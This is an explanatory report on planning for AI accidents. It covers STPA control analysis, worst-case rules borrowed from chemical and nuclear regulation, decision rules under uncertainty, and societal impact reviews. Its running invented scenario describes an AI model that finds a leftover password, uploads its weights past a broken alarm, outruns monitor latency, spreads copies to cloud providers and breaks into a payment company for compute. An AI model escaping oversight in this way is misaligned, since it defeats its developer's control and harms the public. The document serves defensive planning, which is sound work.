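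Planners can get a smaller set by discarding more combinations. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, updates a set that officials built in 2023 with more than 70 experts. The officials started with five uncertainties about AI, which gave 32 combinations, and removed the implausible and inconsistent ones. From the remaining 13, the experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* presents four scenarios. A short list is easier to use, but a vote can remove the scenario that most experts find far-fetched.

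The updated British set describes five possible states of the world in 2030, without giving likelihoods. They range from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and AI causes less disruption than expected, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The Government Office for Science advises departments to write narrower stories of their own for particular policies. The five scenarios can also be used to check a set of accident scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues judged that each accident scenario in their library could occur in at least two of the five worlds, though most fitted Take-Off better than Slow Burn.

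### Deriving scenarios from a control diagram

STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, recommended that AI companies try it, because their safety frameworks mentioned workshops and expert discussions but no systematic way of finding hazards. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied it to an imaginary AI company, reconstructed from public documents, whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. The analysis has four steps:

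1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Carlucci and colleagues listed six losses, including the loss of human control over the company's infrastructure, and eight hazards, such as safeguards too weak for the model's abilities.
2. They draw a diagram of who controls what. In this case the safety team can stop the agent, the engineer instructs it, and the agent changes the company's code. Arrows pointing down represent commands, and arrows pointing up represent the information that comes back.
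3. They ask how each command could become unsafe. Someone might fail to give it, give it when it does harm, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. They work out why each of these errors might happen. The answers are the loss scenarios.

For example, the safety team might stop the agent too late because an approval procedure takes too long or a warning is stuck in a queue. An analyst who looked only for broken components would miss both problems, because no component has broken. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) singles out errors of timing and duration as potentially hard to overcome, because AI and its human controllers can work at different speeds.

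The running example is the company that Carlucci and colleagues modelled. There, a suspicious session reaches a human reviewer about 30 minutes after it ends, but the escaping model takes 27 minutes to send out its weights. Even if the monitor and the reviewer both work as intended, the company finds out after the copy is complete.

Carlucci and colleagues obtained about 250 loss scenarios, which they condensed into about 30 general types. They used one language model to generate the scenarios and another to group them, and checked the individual scenarios independently. Several types apply directly to an escape:

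- The stop command works only if the model cooperates.
- The engineer stops the original process, but other processes that it started keep running.
- The model has moved to a machine that the engineer doesn't know about.
- The company cancels a permission, but an earlier login still works.
- Each team assumes that another team is watching.

They also used a related technique to look for roles that the companies' published safety documents assigned to nobody. The documents gave a named executive team the power to widen a model's use before a full audit, but named nobody with the power to narrow it. A company may well have such a person without saying so, but a planner who cannot name that person when writing a scenario has already found a problem.

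Some dangers have no obvious first cause. Carlucci and colleagues used another technique to trace how safeguards could weaken through ordinary work. Managers grant exceptions to access rules, reviewers face more code every month, and monitoring rules tuned to an old model remain in place after an upgrade. Each change may be reasonable, but together they could let the same mistake pass every check. Planners who think only of sudden accidents would probably miss this, so the set should include at least one scenario that begins months before anyone notices a problem.

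### What each method misses

For the escaped model, STPA would reveal that the stop command doesn't reach the copies, or that the reviewer sees the warning too late. But Carlucci and colleagues drew the boundary of their diagram around the developer, so their analysis would not reveal that no official has the power to make a foreign cloud provider close an account. The ratings by Mengesha and colleagues would reveal that gap, but they don't cover the developer's internal warnings and passwords, so a government could have all 65 capabilities and still learn of the escape a day late.

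Analysts using STPA choose where to draw the system's boundary, and Mylius suggests extending the diagram to include regulators and computing providers. That would enlarge the analysis, and STPA already produces more scenarios than most companies could rehearse. The method also doesn't rank them by importance. Carlucci and colleagues left theirs unranked, arguing that the public data were too poor to support estimates of severity and likelihood. They add that other analysts working from the same documents would probably have drawn a different diagram and found different hazards.

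A developer could reasonably combine the methods by using the axes to choose a varied set of scenarios and STPA to work out how its own controls might fail in each one. It could then write out a few scenarios in full and summarize the rest briefly. Neither paper tested this combination.

### Whether scenarios improve decisions

The studies of AI scenarios have not measured whether using the scenarios leads to better decisions. The Government Office for Science reports that departments across the British government have used its scenarios to test policies. This shows that there is demand for the scenarios, but not that they improved the policies. Mengesha et al. and Carlucci et al. both tested whether a method could produce results. Neither team compared planners who used the method with planners who did not, so neither can give an effect size.

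Mylius describes a pilot at Google that comes closer. Two engineers worked part-time for five months, applying STPA to the reliability of the company's services. They found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is a good result for so little work, if correct. But the figure is a judgement made in hindsight, without a comparison group, and one of the two people who wrote up the pilot also co-wrote the STPA handbook. Google could also compare the analysis with real outages, whereas Carlucci and colleagues count no past catastrophic losses of control.

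Britain's experience in the pandemic is stronger evidence that a narrow set of scenarios does harm, because the inquiry could trace missing preparations to a missing scenario. This case can't show how many lives a wider set would have saved. The evidence therefore supports avoiding narrow sets more strongly than it supports either method of building a broad one.

Researchers could test the effect more directly by randomly assigning teams of engineers to prepare with one scenario, several varied ones, or none, and then giving every team the same unfamiliar emergency. Comparing how long the teams in each group took to contain the model would show how large the effect is, at least in a simulated accident.

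### A scenario written out in full

The scenario below covers the escape in the running example. Its outline follows the American planning scenarios, each of which had an overview, a timeline, assumptions and a list of harms. All the events are invented.

It is a public holiday, and one engineer is on duty. The model's size and the connection speed are as before, but the alarm for transfers above 100 gigabytes is not working. A separate monitor checks the record of each test session and alerts the engineer 30 minutes after a suspicious session ends. Earlier tests have shown that the model can find and exploit common software flaws.

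The first cause is a tester's mistake. The evening before, the tester gives the model a web browser for an overnight test and forgets to remove its access to a shared folder. An old file in the folder contains a working password for a cloud account.

| Time | Event | Warning sign | Who acts or decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 03:00 | The model finds the password and logs in to the cloud account. | Someone logs in to an account that nobody has used for months. | Nobody is watching the account. |
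| 03:05 | The model starts uploading its weights. | Outgoing traffic jumps to the connection's limit. | The alarm should alert the engineer within 90 seconds, but it is broken. |
| 03:32 | The upload finishes and the test session ends. | Traffic drops back to normal. | Nobody notices. |
| 03:40 | A first outside copy starts running and sends the weights to a second cloud provider. | Charges on the cloud account rise sharply. | The first provider's night staff could question the charges. |
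| 04:02 | The monitor's alert arrives. | The alert shows the upload. | The engineer decides whether to stop the test and cut the connection without asking a manager. |
| 04:10 | The engineer changes the cloud password, but the copy stays logged in. A second copy is now running at the second provider. | Activity on the account continues. | The engineer decides whether to telephone the first provider. |
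| 04:45 | The first provider suspends the account. | Staff find the second provider's address in the account's records. | The provider has to decide whether to trust the caller. |
| 06:00 | Staff discover that the test machine could also reach the servers behind the company's public service. | Access records for those servers are incomplete. | The chief executive decides whether to take the service offline while staff check it. |
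| 09:30 | The second provider, which is abroad, closes its account. | The second copy stops responding. | A government agency has to decide whether it can order the closure, and how. |

Before the second copy stops, it breaks into a payment company's servers to get more computing power, and card payments fail at 2,000 shops until noon. The chief executive takes the public service offline for six hours. The 40,000 business customers lose a combined 240,000 hours of service, and several hospitals switch to paper records.

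The timeline gives the planners specific gaps to work on. A working alarm could have let the engineer cut the connection with about 5% of the file sent. The monitor could not have prevented the first copy, however quickly the engineer responded to its alert. Changing the password at 04:10 looked like progress but achieved nothing, a failure taken from the STPA list. The 06:00 decision belongs to the chief executive, so the planners also need to find out who decides if the chief executive is asleep or on a plane.

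### When a scenario is too vague to test

A company could describe the same accident in one sentence: "The model escapes its test environment and seriously disrupts critical infrastructure." Nobody could run a drill from that, because the organisers would not know what the engineer sees first, when to start the clock, whom the engineer can call, or what counts as success.

One way to check whether a scenario is specific enough is to have two teams separately design a drill from it. If the drills have little in common, the scenario is too vague. The American planners wanted a shared set of scenarios partly for a similar reason, because agencies preparing for the same kind of event might otherwise practise for very different consequences.

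Mengesha and colleagues' rating procedure provides another check. A planner should be able to divide the scenario into moments and say, for each one, whether anyone could know what was happening and do something about it. The scenario therefore needs warning signs that a particular person or instrument could detect, and decisions that belong to a particular job, such as "the engineer on duty cuts the connection" rather than "management responds". It should also state how much harm occurs and how long it lasts, so that testers can judge whether a faster response would have reduced it.

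Readers may mistake a vivid, detailed scenario for a prediction. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed Britain's response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, recorded unease that people might misread reasonable worst-case scenarios this way. The American planners generally left out the location to keep their scenarios adaptable. An AI developer can change the details between drills, for example by starting the escape on a busy Monday afternoon with the alarm working and the cloud provider's phone line down.

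## Worst-case analysis

The harm in the scenario just described would have been greater if the first cloud provider had not believed the caller, or if the second had taken a week to close its account. A worst-case estimate depends heavily on how much bad luck the analyst chooses to assume.

American regulators have approached worst-case analysis in two ways. The Environmental Protection Agency tells chemical companies exactly what to assume. The government once required a worst-case analysis in environmental reviews without specifying the assumptions, and it repealed that requirement in 1986.

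### The chemical-accident rule

Under EPA's Risk Management Program, companies that hold large amounts of certain toxic or flammable substances must calculate how far the harm from an accidental release would spread. Training slides from the California Unified Program (2025) list what they must assume in the worst case:

- The largest amount in any single vessel or pipe escapes.
- A gas escapes over 10 minutes, while a liquid spills instantly.
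- The release happens at ground level, in very stable air and a wind of only 1.5 metres per second, so a cloud of gas disperses slowly.
- For liquids, the temperature is the highest of the past three years.

EPA's *How many worst-case release scenarios must be analyzed and documented* defines the worst case as the release whose harm would reach farthest. A process can qualify for lighter duties only if its worst case would not reach the public. *Accidental Releases Analyzing Worst Case Scenarios*, guidance from South Carolina's environmental regulator (SCDHEC), explains that companies may count only passive safeguards and procedures that limit the quantity on site in the calculation. A wall around a tank counts, but an alarm does not, because passive safeguards must work without power or a human decision.

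The worst-case calculation doesn't require a probability estimate, and a company can't reduce the result by assuming windy weather. The rule, as reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, allows a proprietary computer model only if the regulator gets access to it.

Fixed assumptions can be wrong for a particular plant. When EPA proposed the ten-minute release assumption in 1995, Quest Consultants' *Defining Worst Case Releases for the EPA Risk Management Program* objected that this oversimplified real accidents and could severely understate or overstate the harm. The criticism is fair for any single result, but it matters less to a regulator comparing thousands of plants.

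The rule partly makes up for this by requiring a likelier alternative case for all but the lowest-risk processes. SCDHEC's *Offsite Consequences of Accidental Releases* specifies using the site's typical weather for this case. Emergency planners therefore get both an outer limit and an accident they can realistically practise for. In February 2026, EPA proposed loosening the programme. The law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) describes the main targets as duties the agency added in 2024.

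A regulator could fix the assumptions for an escaped AI model in much the same way:

| Chemical release | Possible equivalent for an escaped model |
|---|---|
| The largest amount in one vessel escapes | The complete weights of the company's most capable model leave |
| The release takes 10 minutes | The transfer runs at the connection's top speed |
| The air is almost still | It is a public holiday, with one engineer on duty |
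| Only passive safeguards count | The alarm and the monitor fail, but a physical limit on the connection's speed still works |
| Alternative case with typical weather | Alternative case on a normal weekday, with the alarm working |

The comparison fails at the last step. Engineers know how a gas cloud spreads, so they can convert tonnes of chlorine into a distance, but nobody has a formula that converts copies of a model into deaths or dollars. Fixed assumptions could make companies' estimates of the number of copies comparable, but the analyst would still have to argue separately about what those copies might do.

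### The withdrawn environmental-review rule

The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before they carry out major projects. In 1978, the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversaw these reviews, issued a rule for cases where an agency lacked important information and could not get it, or could get it only at exorbitant cost. If the agency went ahead anyway, it had to include a worst-case analysis and indicate how likely the worst case was.

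Unlike EPA's rule for chemicals, this rule did not specify quantities, times or weather conditions, so courts had to decide how far an agency's analysis had to go. In a 1983 case about a planned oil port in Galveston Bay, Texas, a federal appeals court required the Army Corps of Engineers to analyse the loss of a tanker's entire cargo in the bay. That was a definite event with a known upper limit, but the possible harm from other projects, such as spraying a pesticide whose long-term effects were unknown, had no obvious limit.

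The Council first tried to add a minimum probability, but dropped the idea after critics warned that it would weaken the analysis of unlikely disasters. In its next proposal, the Council on Environmental Quality (1985) worried that the rule was leading courts to push agencies beyond the "rule of reason", the legal principle that an agency need not discuss remote and highly speculative consequences. Most of the 184 comments it received favoured a change. In its final decision, the Council on Environmental Quality (1986) called worst-case analysis an unproductive method that could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation".

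Under the replacement, an agency that could not get the information had to take four steps:

1. State that the information was missing.
2. Explain why it mattered.
3. Summarise the credible scientific evidence, including responsible opposing views.
4. Evaluate the effects with methods that scientists generally accept.

The rule still covered unlikely catastrophes, provided that the analysis was based on credible scientific evidence and not on "pure conjecture". Agencies no longer had to state a probability, though the Council encouraged them to give one where the data were fairly reliable.

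Opponents suspected that agencies disliked worst-case analysis because it made them admit the possible harm from projects they favoured. The Council conceded that such analyses were possible, but considered its own approach less sensational and more careful. *Worst Case Analysis* (O'Meara, 1989) recounts that an appeals court in the western states kept requiring them because it held that the duty came from earlier court decisions. The Supreme Court rejected that view later in 1989. The four steps are no longer required either, because the Council abolished all its regulations under the Act, a decision it made final in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (Council on Environmental Quality, 2026).

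An AI law that told developers to analyse the worst case would probably run into the same problem. The credible-evidence test is a better starting point, but lawmakers would need to apply it to each step of a scenario. No AI model has caused a catastrophe by escaping, so a test applied to the whole scenario would exclude every scenario of this kind. The invented developer has evidence for most of the steps. Its own trials show how often the model finds a password, and the speed of the network is known. If an analyst added that the copies would shut down every power station in the country within an hour, that step would need its own evidence.

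A developer could also avoid producing evidence by never running the test. The Council addressed this problem by requiring agencies to obtain essential information unless the cost was exorbitant, a requirement it kept in 1986. Running a few hundred trials of an escape scenario would cost an AI company very little.

### Accidents inside and beyond the design

Nuclear regulators use worst cases to decide what a plant must survive. A design-basis accident, such as a break in a large cooling pipe, is one that the plant's safety systems must withstand without endangering the public. The operator has to demonstrate this under pessimistic assumptions. A beyond-design-basis accident is possible, but regulators considered it too unlikely to require the whole plant to withstand it, so the operator prepares to limit the damage.

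Nuclear plants are designed to withstand some accidents but not others. This distinction keeps worst-case analysis from requiring protection against everything, but it makes safety depend heavily on where the line is drawn. The defences at Fukushima in Japan allowed for a tsunami of about 6 metres. The tsunami that struck in March 2011 reached about 14 metres and cut off power to the cooling systems. American regulators responded by ordering plants to keep portable pumps and generators for accidents beyond their design.

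For the invented developer, an escape attempt by the model while the alarm is broken and one engineer is on duty could be a design-basis accident. The company would then have to show that a complete copy of the model could not get out. A scenario in which copies are already running at ten foreign providers would be beyond the design basis, and the company would need a plan for finding them and limiting the harm.

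Deciding which accidents belong on each side of the line is harder for AI developers than for reactor engineers. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that nuclear engineers can specify in advance most of the ways a reactor might fail, whereas general-purpose AI can do many things in many settings. A developer would have to reconsider the line with each new model. A company that drew the line itself would also save money by leaving out accidents that are expensive to guard against.

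### Bounds, reverse stress tests and safety margins

A bounding assumption replaces an unknown quantity with the worst value it could take. In the running example, the first outside copy took about 30 minutes to start a second. If every copy did the same and nobody noticed for six hours, the number of copies would double 12 times, to 4,096. But each copy of such a large model might need 16 specialised chips, so 4,096 copies would need more than 65,000. If the stolen cloud accounts could rent only 800 chips between them, the limit would be 50 copies.

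The lower figure is reliable only if the model can't get around the limit. In the scenario, a copy of the model broke into a payment company's servers to get more computing power, so a rental limit is not an upper bound. The analyst should report both figures and the assumptions behind each.

A reverse stress test starts from the disaster and works back. Banks, for example, start from their own collapse and ask which losses would cause it. The AI developer could start from a situation in which copies of its model are still running after a week and nobody can stop them. Three things would all have to be true:

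- A complete set of weights left the company.
- The copies kept getting computing power.
- Nobody with the power to shut down the machines knew where they were.

Planners would then work back from each condition to its possible causes. The weights might have left because the model uploaded them, a thief stole them, or an employee leaked them, and any one of these would be enough.

Engineers draw this kind of backward reasoning as a fault tree. Jackson and colleagues trace the first large-scale use of fault trees together with event trees, which run forwards from a first failure, to a 1975 American study of reactor safety. A fault tree is useful even without probabilities because it shows the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the disaster. In the written scenario, a forgotten password and a broken alarm were enough to let a complete copy out, so the company had no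 other safeguard that would have worked in time. Working backwards also makes it harder for planners to stop at a level of harm they are comfortable considering.

One weakness of using fault trees for AI is that the analyst can include only failures that somebody has thought of. Carlucci and colleagues considered both kinds of tree but rejected them on methodological grounds and chose control diagrams instead.

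Planners can also add a safety margin to response times, like the one the EU Code requires for test results. The developer might know that its alarm takes 90 seconds and that engineers in drills cut the connection within 5 minutes. If planners allow 15 minutes for a tired engineer, the connection closes after 16.5 minutes, before the 27 minutes needed for a complete copy. But upgrading the connection from 10 to 40 gigabits per second would cut the copying time to under 7 minutes and eliminate the margin.

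Safety margins can accumulate unnoticed. If five analysts in a row each double their figure to be safe, the final estimate is 32 times too high. Using best estimates throughout and adding one stated margin at the end is clearer. Having a large figure in a plan is also not enough to prepare an organization. BP had one in its oil-spill plan before the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

### Quantitative models of AI misuse

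The EU Code requires signatories to use state-of-the-art risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues report that experts do not agree on what that is. The most detailed attempts concern AI misuse. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, they multiplied the number of attackers, the yearly attempts per attacker, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. They estimated these quantities first for attackers without AI and then for attackers using models that could pass particular tests.

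Nine cybersecurity experts supplied the estimates for one kind of attack, and a language model posing as various experts supplied the rest. Where Murray and colleagues could compare the two, the humans expected much larger increases in risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the starting value. The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

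In July 2026, Anterola, Ball and colleagues estimated in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion a year to the harm from cybercrime. Their estimate starts from a worldwide total of $500 billion without AI, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The added harm is proportional to that total, so this range alone would put it between about $14 billion and $136 billion.

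Other inputs are even less certain. The team chose most of them by judgement, and assumed that defenders gain nothing from AI. About 73% of the added harm comes from phishing and other common attacks, which defenders already use AI to counter. If defenders prevented three-quarters of that harm, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. The evidence on capability also comes from few trials. Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, but a result of 2 in 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%.

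Anterola and colleagues therefore make only one strong claim, that the added harm from public access would exceed $1 billion a year across the whole range. They took that benchmark from the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53, which concerns a single incident, whereas their figure is a yearly total, mostly from small crimes. It could help a company decide whether to restrict access, but it can't replace a worst-case analysis because it doesn't estimate the harm from the largest single attack.

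For biological attacks, the team judged the evidence too limited to give a number. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives one for epidemics that individuals or very small groups start deliberately. Its model combines six quantities, including how many people could make a virus, how many would try and how many would die. Righetti then considered a scenario in which AI enabled an extra 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan the attack. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work and gave their own estimates.

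| | Yearly chance of an epidemic (90% range) | Expected deaths per year (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti, baseline | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 2,000 (146–35,000) |
| Righetti, with AI help | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Reviewers, baseline | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 2,000 (100–68,000) |
| Reviewers, with AI help | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The central estimates are close, but each range is wide enough to overlap with the range before AI. Righetti also co-wrote a larger survey, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), so its similar results are not fully independent support. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median estimate among 46 experts was a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic,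 rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the researchers found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

The survey is more informative about safeguards than about the level of risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, the median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders. An expert who is wrong about the level could still be right that screening removes most of the increase. For a worst-case analysis, the upper end of Righetti's range is more useful than the middle, because it shows how bad things could be if several uncertain quantities all turned out badly.

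### Deciding when nobody agrees on the probability

Estimates for the gravest risks vary even more. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares language models' answers with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers range from 0% to 70%, with a median of 5%. The language models mostly answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, but their agreement is weak evidence because it may come from learning from similar text.

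*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks over a five-year horizon. On average, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Assuming practical safeguards were in place, their average estimate still exceeded 10% for five risks. These averages reflect the experts' beliefs and cannot show how often such disasters would happen.

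A company can sometimes decide without settling the disagreement. Suppose the invented developer can buy a $5 million fail-safe that would cut the loss in an escape from $1,000 million to $100 million. If the probability of an escape is *p*, the expected cost in millions is 1,000*p* without the fail-safe and 5 + 100*p* with it. Buying is cheaper on average when *p* exceeds 5/900, or about 0.56%.

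Suppose the company's experts put the probability anywhere from 0.01% to 5%. At 0.01%, the device saves an average of $90,000 and isn't worth its price. At 5%, it saves an average of $45 million, nine times its price. Averaging the estimates doesn't help much, because the answer depends on the kind of average. The device is worth buying at the ordinary average of the two extremes, about 2.5%, but not at their geometric mean, about 0.22%, which suits quantities that differ by large factors.

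Minimax regret is a decision rule that doesn't require probabilities. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have in the same scenario. The company works out the largest regret each choice could lead to, then picks the choice for which it is smallest.

| Choice | Cost if no escape | Cost if escape | Regret if no escape | Regret if escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the fail-safe | 5 | 105 | 5 | 0 |
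| Do without | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 895 |

If the company buys the device and nothing happens, it has wasted $5 million. If it doesn't buy and the model escapes, it has lost $895 million more than it would have with the device. Minimax regret therefore favours buying.

### When minimax regret gives absurd advice

Suppose the same device cost $400 million. The largest regret would be $400 million from buying and $500 million from not buying, so the company should still buy, even if everyone agreed that the chance of an escape was one in a billion. Under this rule, the company should buy at any price below $450 million, which is the most it would pay if it thought an escape had a 50% chance. In effect, using minimax regret means assuming a 50% chance of every accident that anyone can describe, and a company that budgeted for meteorite strikes this way would soon go bankrupt.

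Adding an option that nobody wants can also change the rule's result. Suppose a manager suggests closing the monitoring team, which would save $200 million but bring the total cost of an escape to $1,500 million. The regret from buying the $400 million device and seeing no escape is now $600 million, because the company could have saved $200 million instead. The largest regret from doing nothing is still $500 million. Closing the team has a maximum regret of $1,000 million, so the rule rejects it, but adding it to the list makes the company do nothing instead of buying the device.

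A better version keeps the range of probabilities that experts defend and compares the expected costs of the company's choices at each end. Buying the $5 million device would leave the company at most $4.91 million worse off on average than not buying, if the probability is 0.01%. Not buying could leave it $40 million worse off on average, if the probability is 5%. The second loss is larger, so the company should buy. The $400 million device isn't worth its price even at 5%, so the company should refuse it. By this method, it would pay up to about $22.5 million for the device.

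The result now depends on who sets the top of the range. Raising it from 5% to 50% could justify a far more expensive device, so the credible-evidence test from environmental law is useful too. An expert who wants to extend the range should have to point to a test result, an incident or an accepted method.

Governments can also look for measures valuable under several decision rules. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, one rule worked like insurance against the very worst scenarios. The capabilities needed only in those scenarios all involved containment of computing power, models, services in use or infrastructure. The ratings are too few to rely on, but a short list like this would at least be practical to examine.

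### The objection that AI's worst case has no limit

A sceptic may argue that this kind of analysis does not work for advanced AI because the worst case is human extinction. If planners treat extinction as an infinite loss, any probability above zero produces an infinite expected loss, and any measure that might reduce the risk is justified, whatever it requires.

Treating disasters as infinite losses would justify opposite measures equally well. A ban on AI agents might prevent a loss of control, but it might also deprive scientists of the tools to stop an engineered plague. If both losses are infinite, a government can't use the calculation to decide whether to ban the agents. Comparing measures therefore requires finite numbers.

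American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million. At that figure, the death of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, and reducing its probability by one in a million would be worth $80 billion. But nobody can measure an effect that small, so it is difficult to show that a precaution achieves it. Planners should therefore demand evidence of a precaution's benefit as well as of the danger.

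Most worst-case analyses also cover something narrower than human extinction. The EPA, for example, asks a chemical plant to analyse the failure of its single largest vessel. An AI developer can likewise analyse a particular model on a particular network, stating the number of chips and the hours until discovery. The analysis is less convincing if the model can acquire more chips by itself, and the analyst should say so instead of inventing a limit.

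Most researchers who worry about extinction don't rely on tiny probabilities. A median estimate of 5% would justify very large precautions on an ordinary expected-value calculation, so a sceptic has to dispute the estimate itself. Less extreme decisions don't depend on that dispute. The $5 million fail-safe is worth buying if the chance of an escape is above 0.56%. The $400 million version is worth buying only if the chance is above 44%, and the possibility of a worse disaster lowers that threshold only if the device would help to prevent it.

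## Reviewing effects on society

A model can do harm even when it works as its developer intended. If thousands of companies use it instead of hiring trainees, no alarm goes off and nobody breaks a rule, so accident scenarios would probably leave out the effect. A societal review looks for harms like this, as well as the wider effects of an accident and of the emergency response.

No law requires a frontier developer to carry out a complete review. The EU Code covers part of it. The EU AI Act and a Canadian directive impose similar duties on organisations that use AI, and the Council of Europe has published a voluntary method.

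### What reviewers would examine

To assess effects on jobs and wages, reviewers would ask which tasks the model can take over, who does them now, and whether employers would respond by cutting staff, pay or hiring.

Concentration of power is harder to measure. A minister who gives an unlawful order usually needs many officials to carry it out, and some may refuse. If a model could do their work, the minister would no longer need them. Reviewers could list tasks that now require many people to cooperate and test whether the model would do them for one person.

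Before an election, reviewers would want to know how many voters ask the model about politics, whether its answers change opinions in controlled trials, and how quickly the developer could correct an error, since a correction after polling day would be too late.

To measure dependence on a model, reviewers would have to count the hospitals and payment firms that use it and also trace their backups. For example, two payment firms might each name the other as a backup while both rely on the same model.

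Averages can also hide harm to particular groups. If a model gives wrong answers about welfare benefits 2% of the time, the rate could be 21% for the 5% of people who write in a minority language and 1% for everyone else.

### What the EU Code and the AI Act require

When a signatory lists its model's risks, it must draw on the examples in Appendix 1 of the Code. These include risks to economic security, democratic processes, the environment and public mental health, and risks from concentration of power. But the signatory has to write scenarios only for the risks it identifies as systemic. The European Commission defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through the businesses that use the model.

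The first condition could exclude many slow harms. A developer might argue that older, cheaper models already replace trainees, so the job losses are not specific to advanced ones. Elections are better protected, because large-scale manipulation is one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. The Code mentions public surveys and community consultations as ways to gather information, but requires neither.

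The EU AI Act's *Article 27* requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from certain organisations that use high-risk AI systems. They include public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using the system, the organisation must write down:

- what it will use the system for, and in which of its processes
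- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- what specific harms those groups could suffer
- how people will oversee the system
- what it will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints

The deployer must send the results to a national regulator and update the assessment when circumstances change. The AI Office is supposed to write a questionnaire to help with this, and *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) sets out key elements for a template. The duty applies to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, according to the compliance vendor Aona's *AI Impact Assessment Template*.

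A bank that uses a general-purpose model to score loan applicants would therefore have to write an assessment, but the model's developer would not. The article also exempts AI used to run critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply, so the assessments won't show how many power companies depend on one model.

### Canada's scoring system

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they automate a decision about, for example, a visa or a benefit. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risks and 41 about safeguards. The risk answers add up to a maximum of 169 points, and the percentage scored determines which of four impact levels applies. Higher levels require stricter measures, such as more human involvement in decisions. The department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase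 and again before putting the system into use, and publishes the final results.

A system that scores 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, is at Level III, "high impact". If the department earns at least 80% of the 77 points for safeguards, it may deduct 15% from the risk score. That lowers the score to 76.5 points, or 45%, and moves the system to Level II, "moderate impact".

Consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 points, so a department could earn none of them and still qualify for the deduction. Under the instructions, officials who don't know an answer should choose the option with the lowest score. This is sensible for questions about safeguards, but on questions about risk it makes an uninvestigated system look safer, so a cautious regulator would have officials choose the highest score there instead.

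The tool covers one government decision at a time. If fifty departments built systems on the same model, fifty assessments could each show a moderate impact, and nobody would have to consider what would happen if the model failed everywhere at once.

### The Council of Europe's method

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has a method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) has four parts: an analysis of the system and its setting, consultation with the people affected, a detailed assessment, and a plan for reducing the harm.

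Early on, the team answers "zero questions" about whether to build or use the system at all, including whether existing methods would solve the problem better. It then rates each possible harm by four measures:

- scale, meaning how serious the harm is
- scope, meaning how many people it affects and for how long
- reversibility, meaning how far those people could return to their earlier situation
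- probability

When estimating scope, the team also considers whether the system could contribute to a wider harm alongside similar systems. A developer that followed this advice would have to look beyond its own share of the damage. But the method is voluntary, and users may skip parts or choose how to combine the ratings, so two teams could reach different conclusions about the same model.

### A worked case: programmers' jobs

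A practical review needs eight steps: scope, baseline, affected groups, pathways of effect, size, reversibility, measures and monitoring. Suppose the hypothetical developer wants to release a model that can write and test routine code by itself. The developer's 40,000 business customers employ a total of 100,000 programmers, and the review covers those jobs during the first year.

The developer chose programmers because they rank first in Anthropic's *Labor market impacts*, a March 2026 study. Anthropic compared the tasks in about 800 American occupations with records of how people use its model Claude. It gave tasks Claude did by itself full weight and tasks Claude helped with half weight, then averaged the results by working time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption* reports that programmers scored 74.5% and customer service representatives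 70.1%. These scores measure how much of a job AI already does or helps with, not how many people will lose their jobs.

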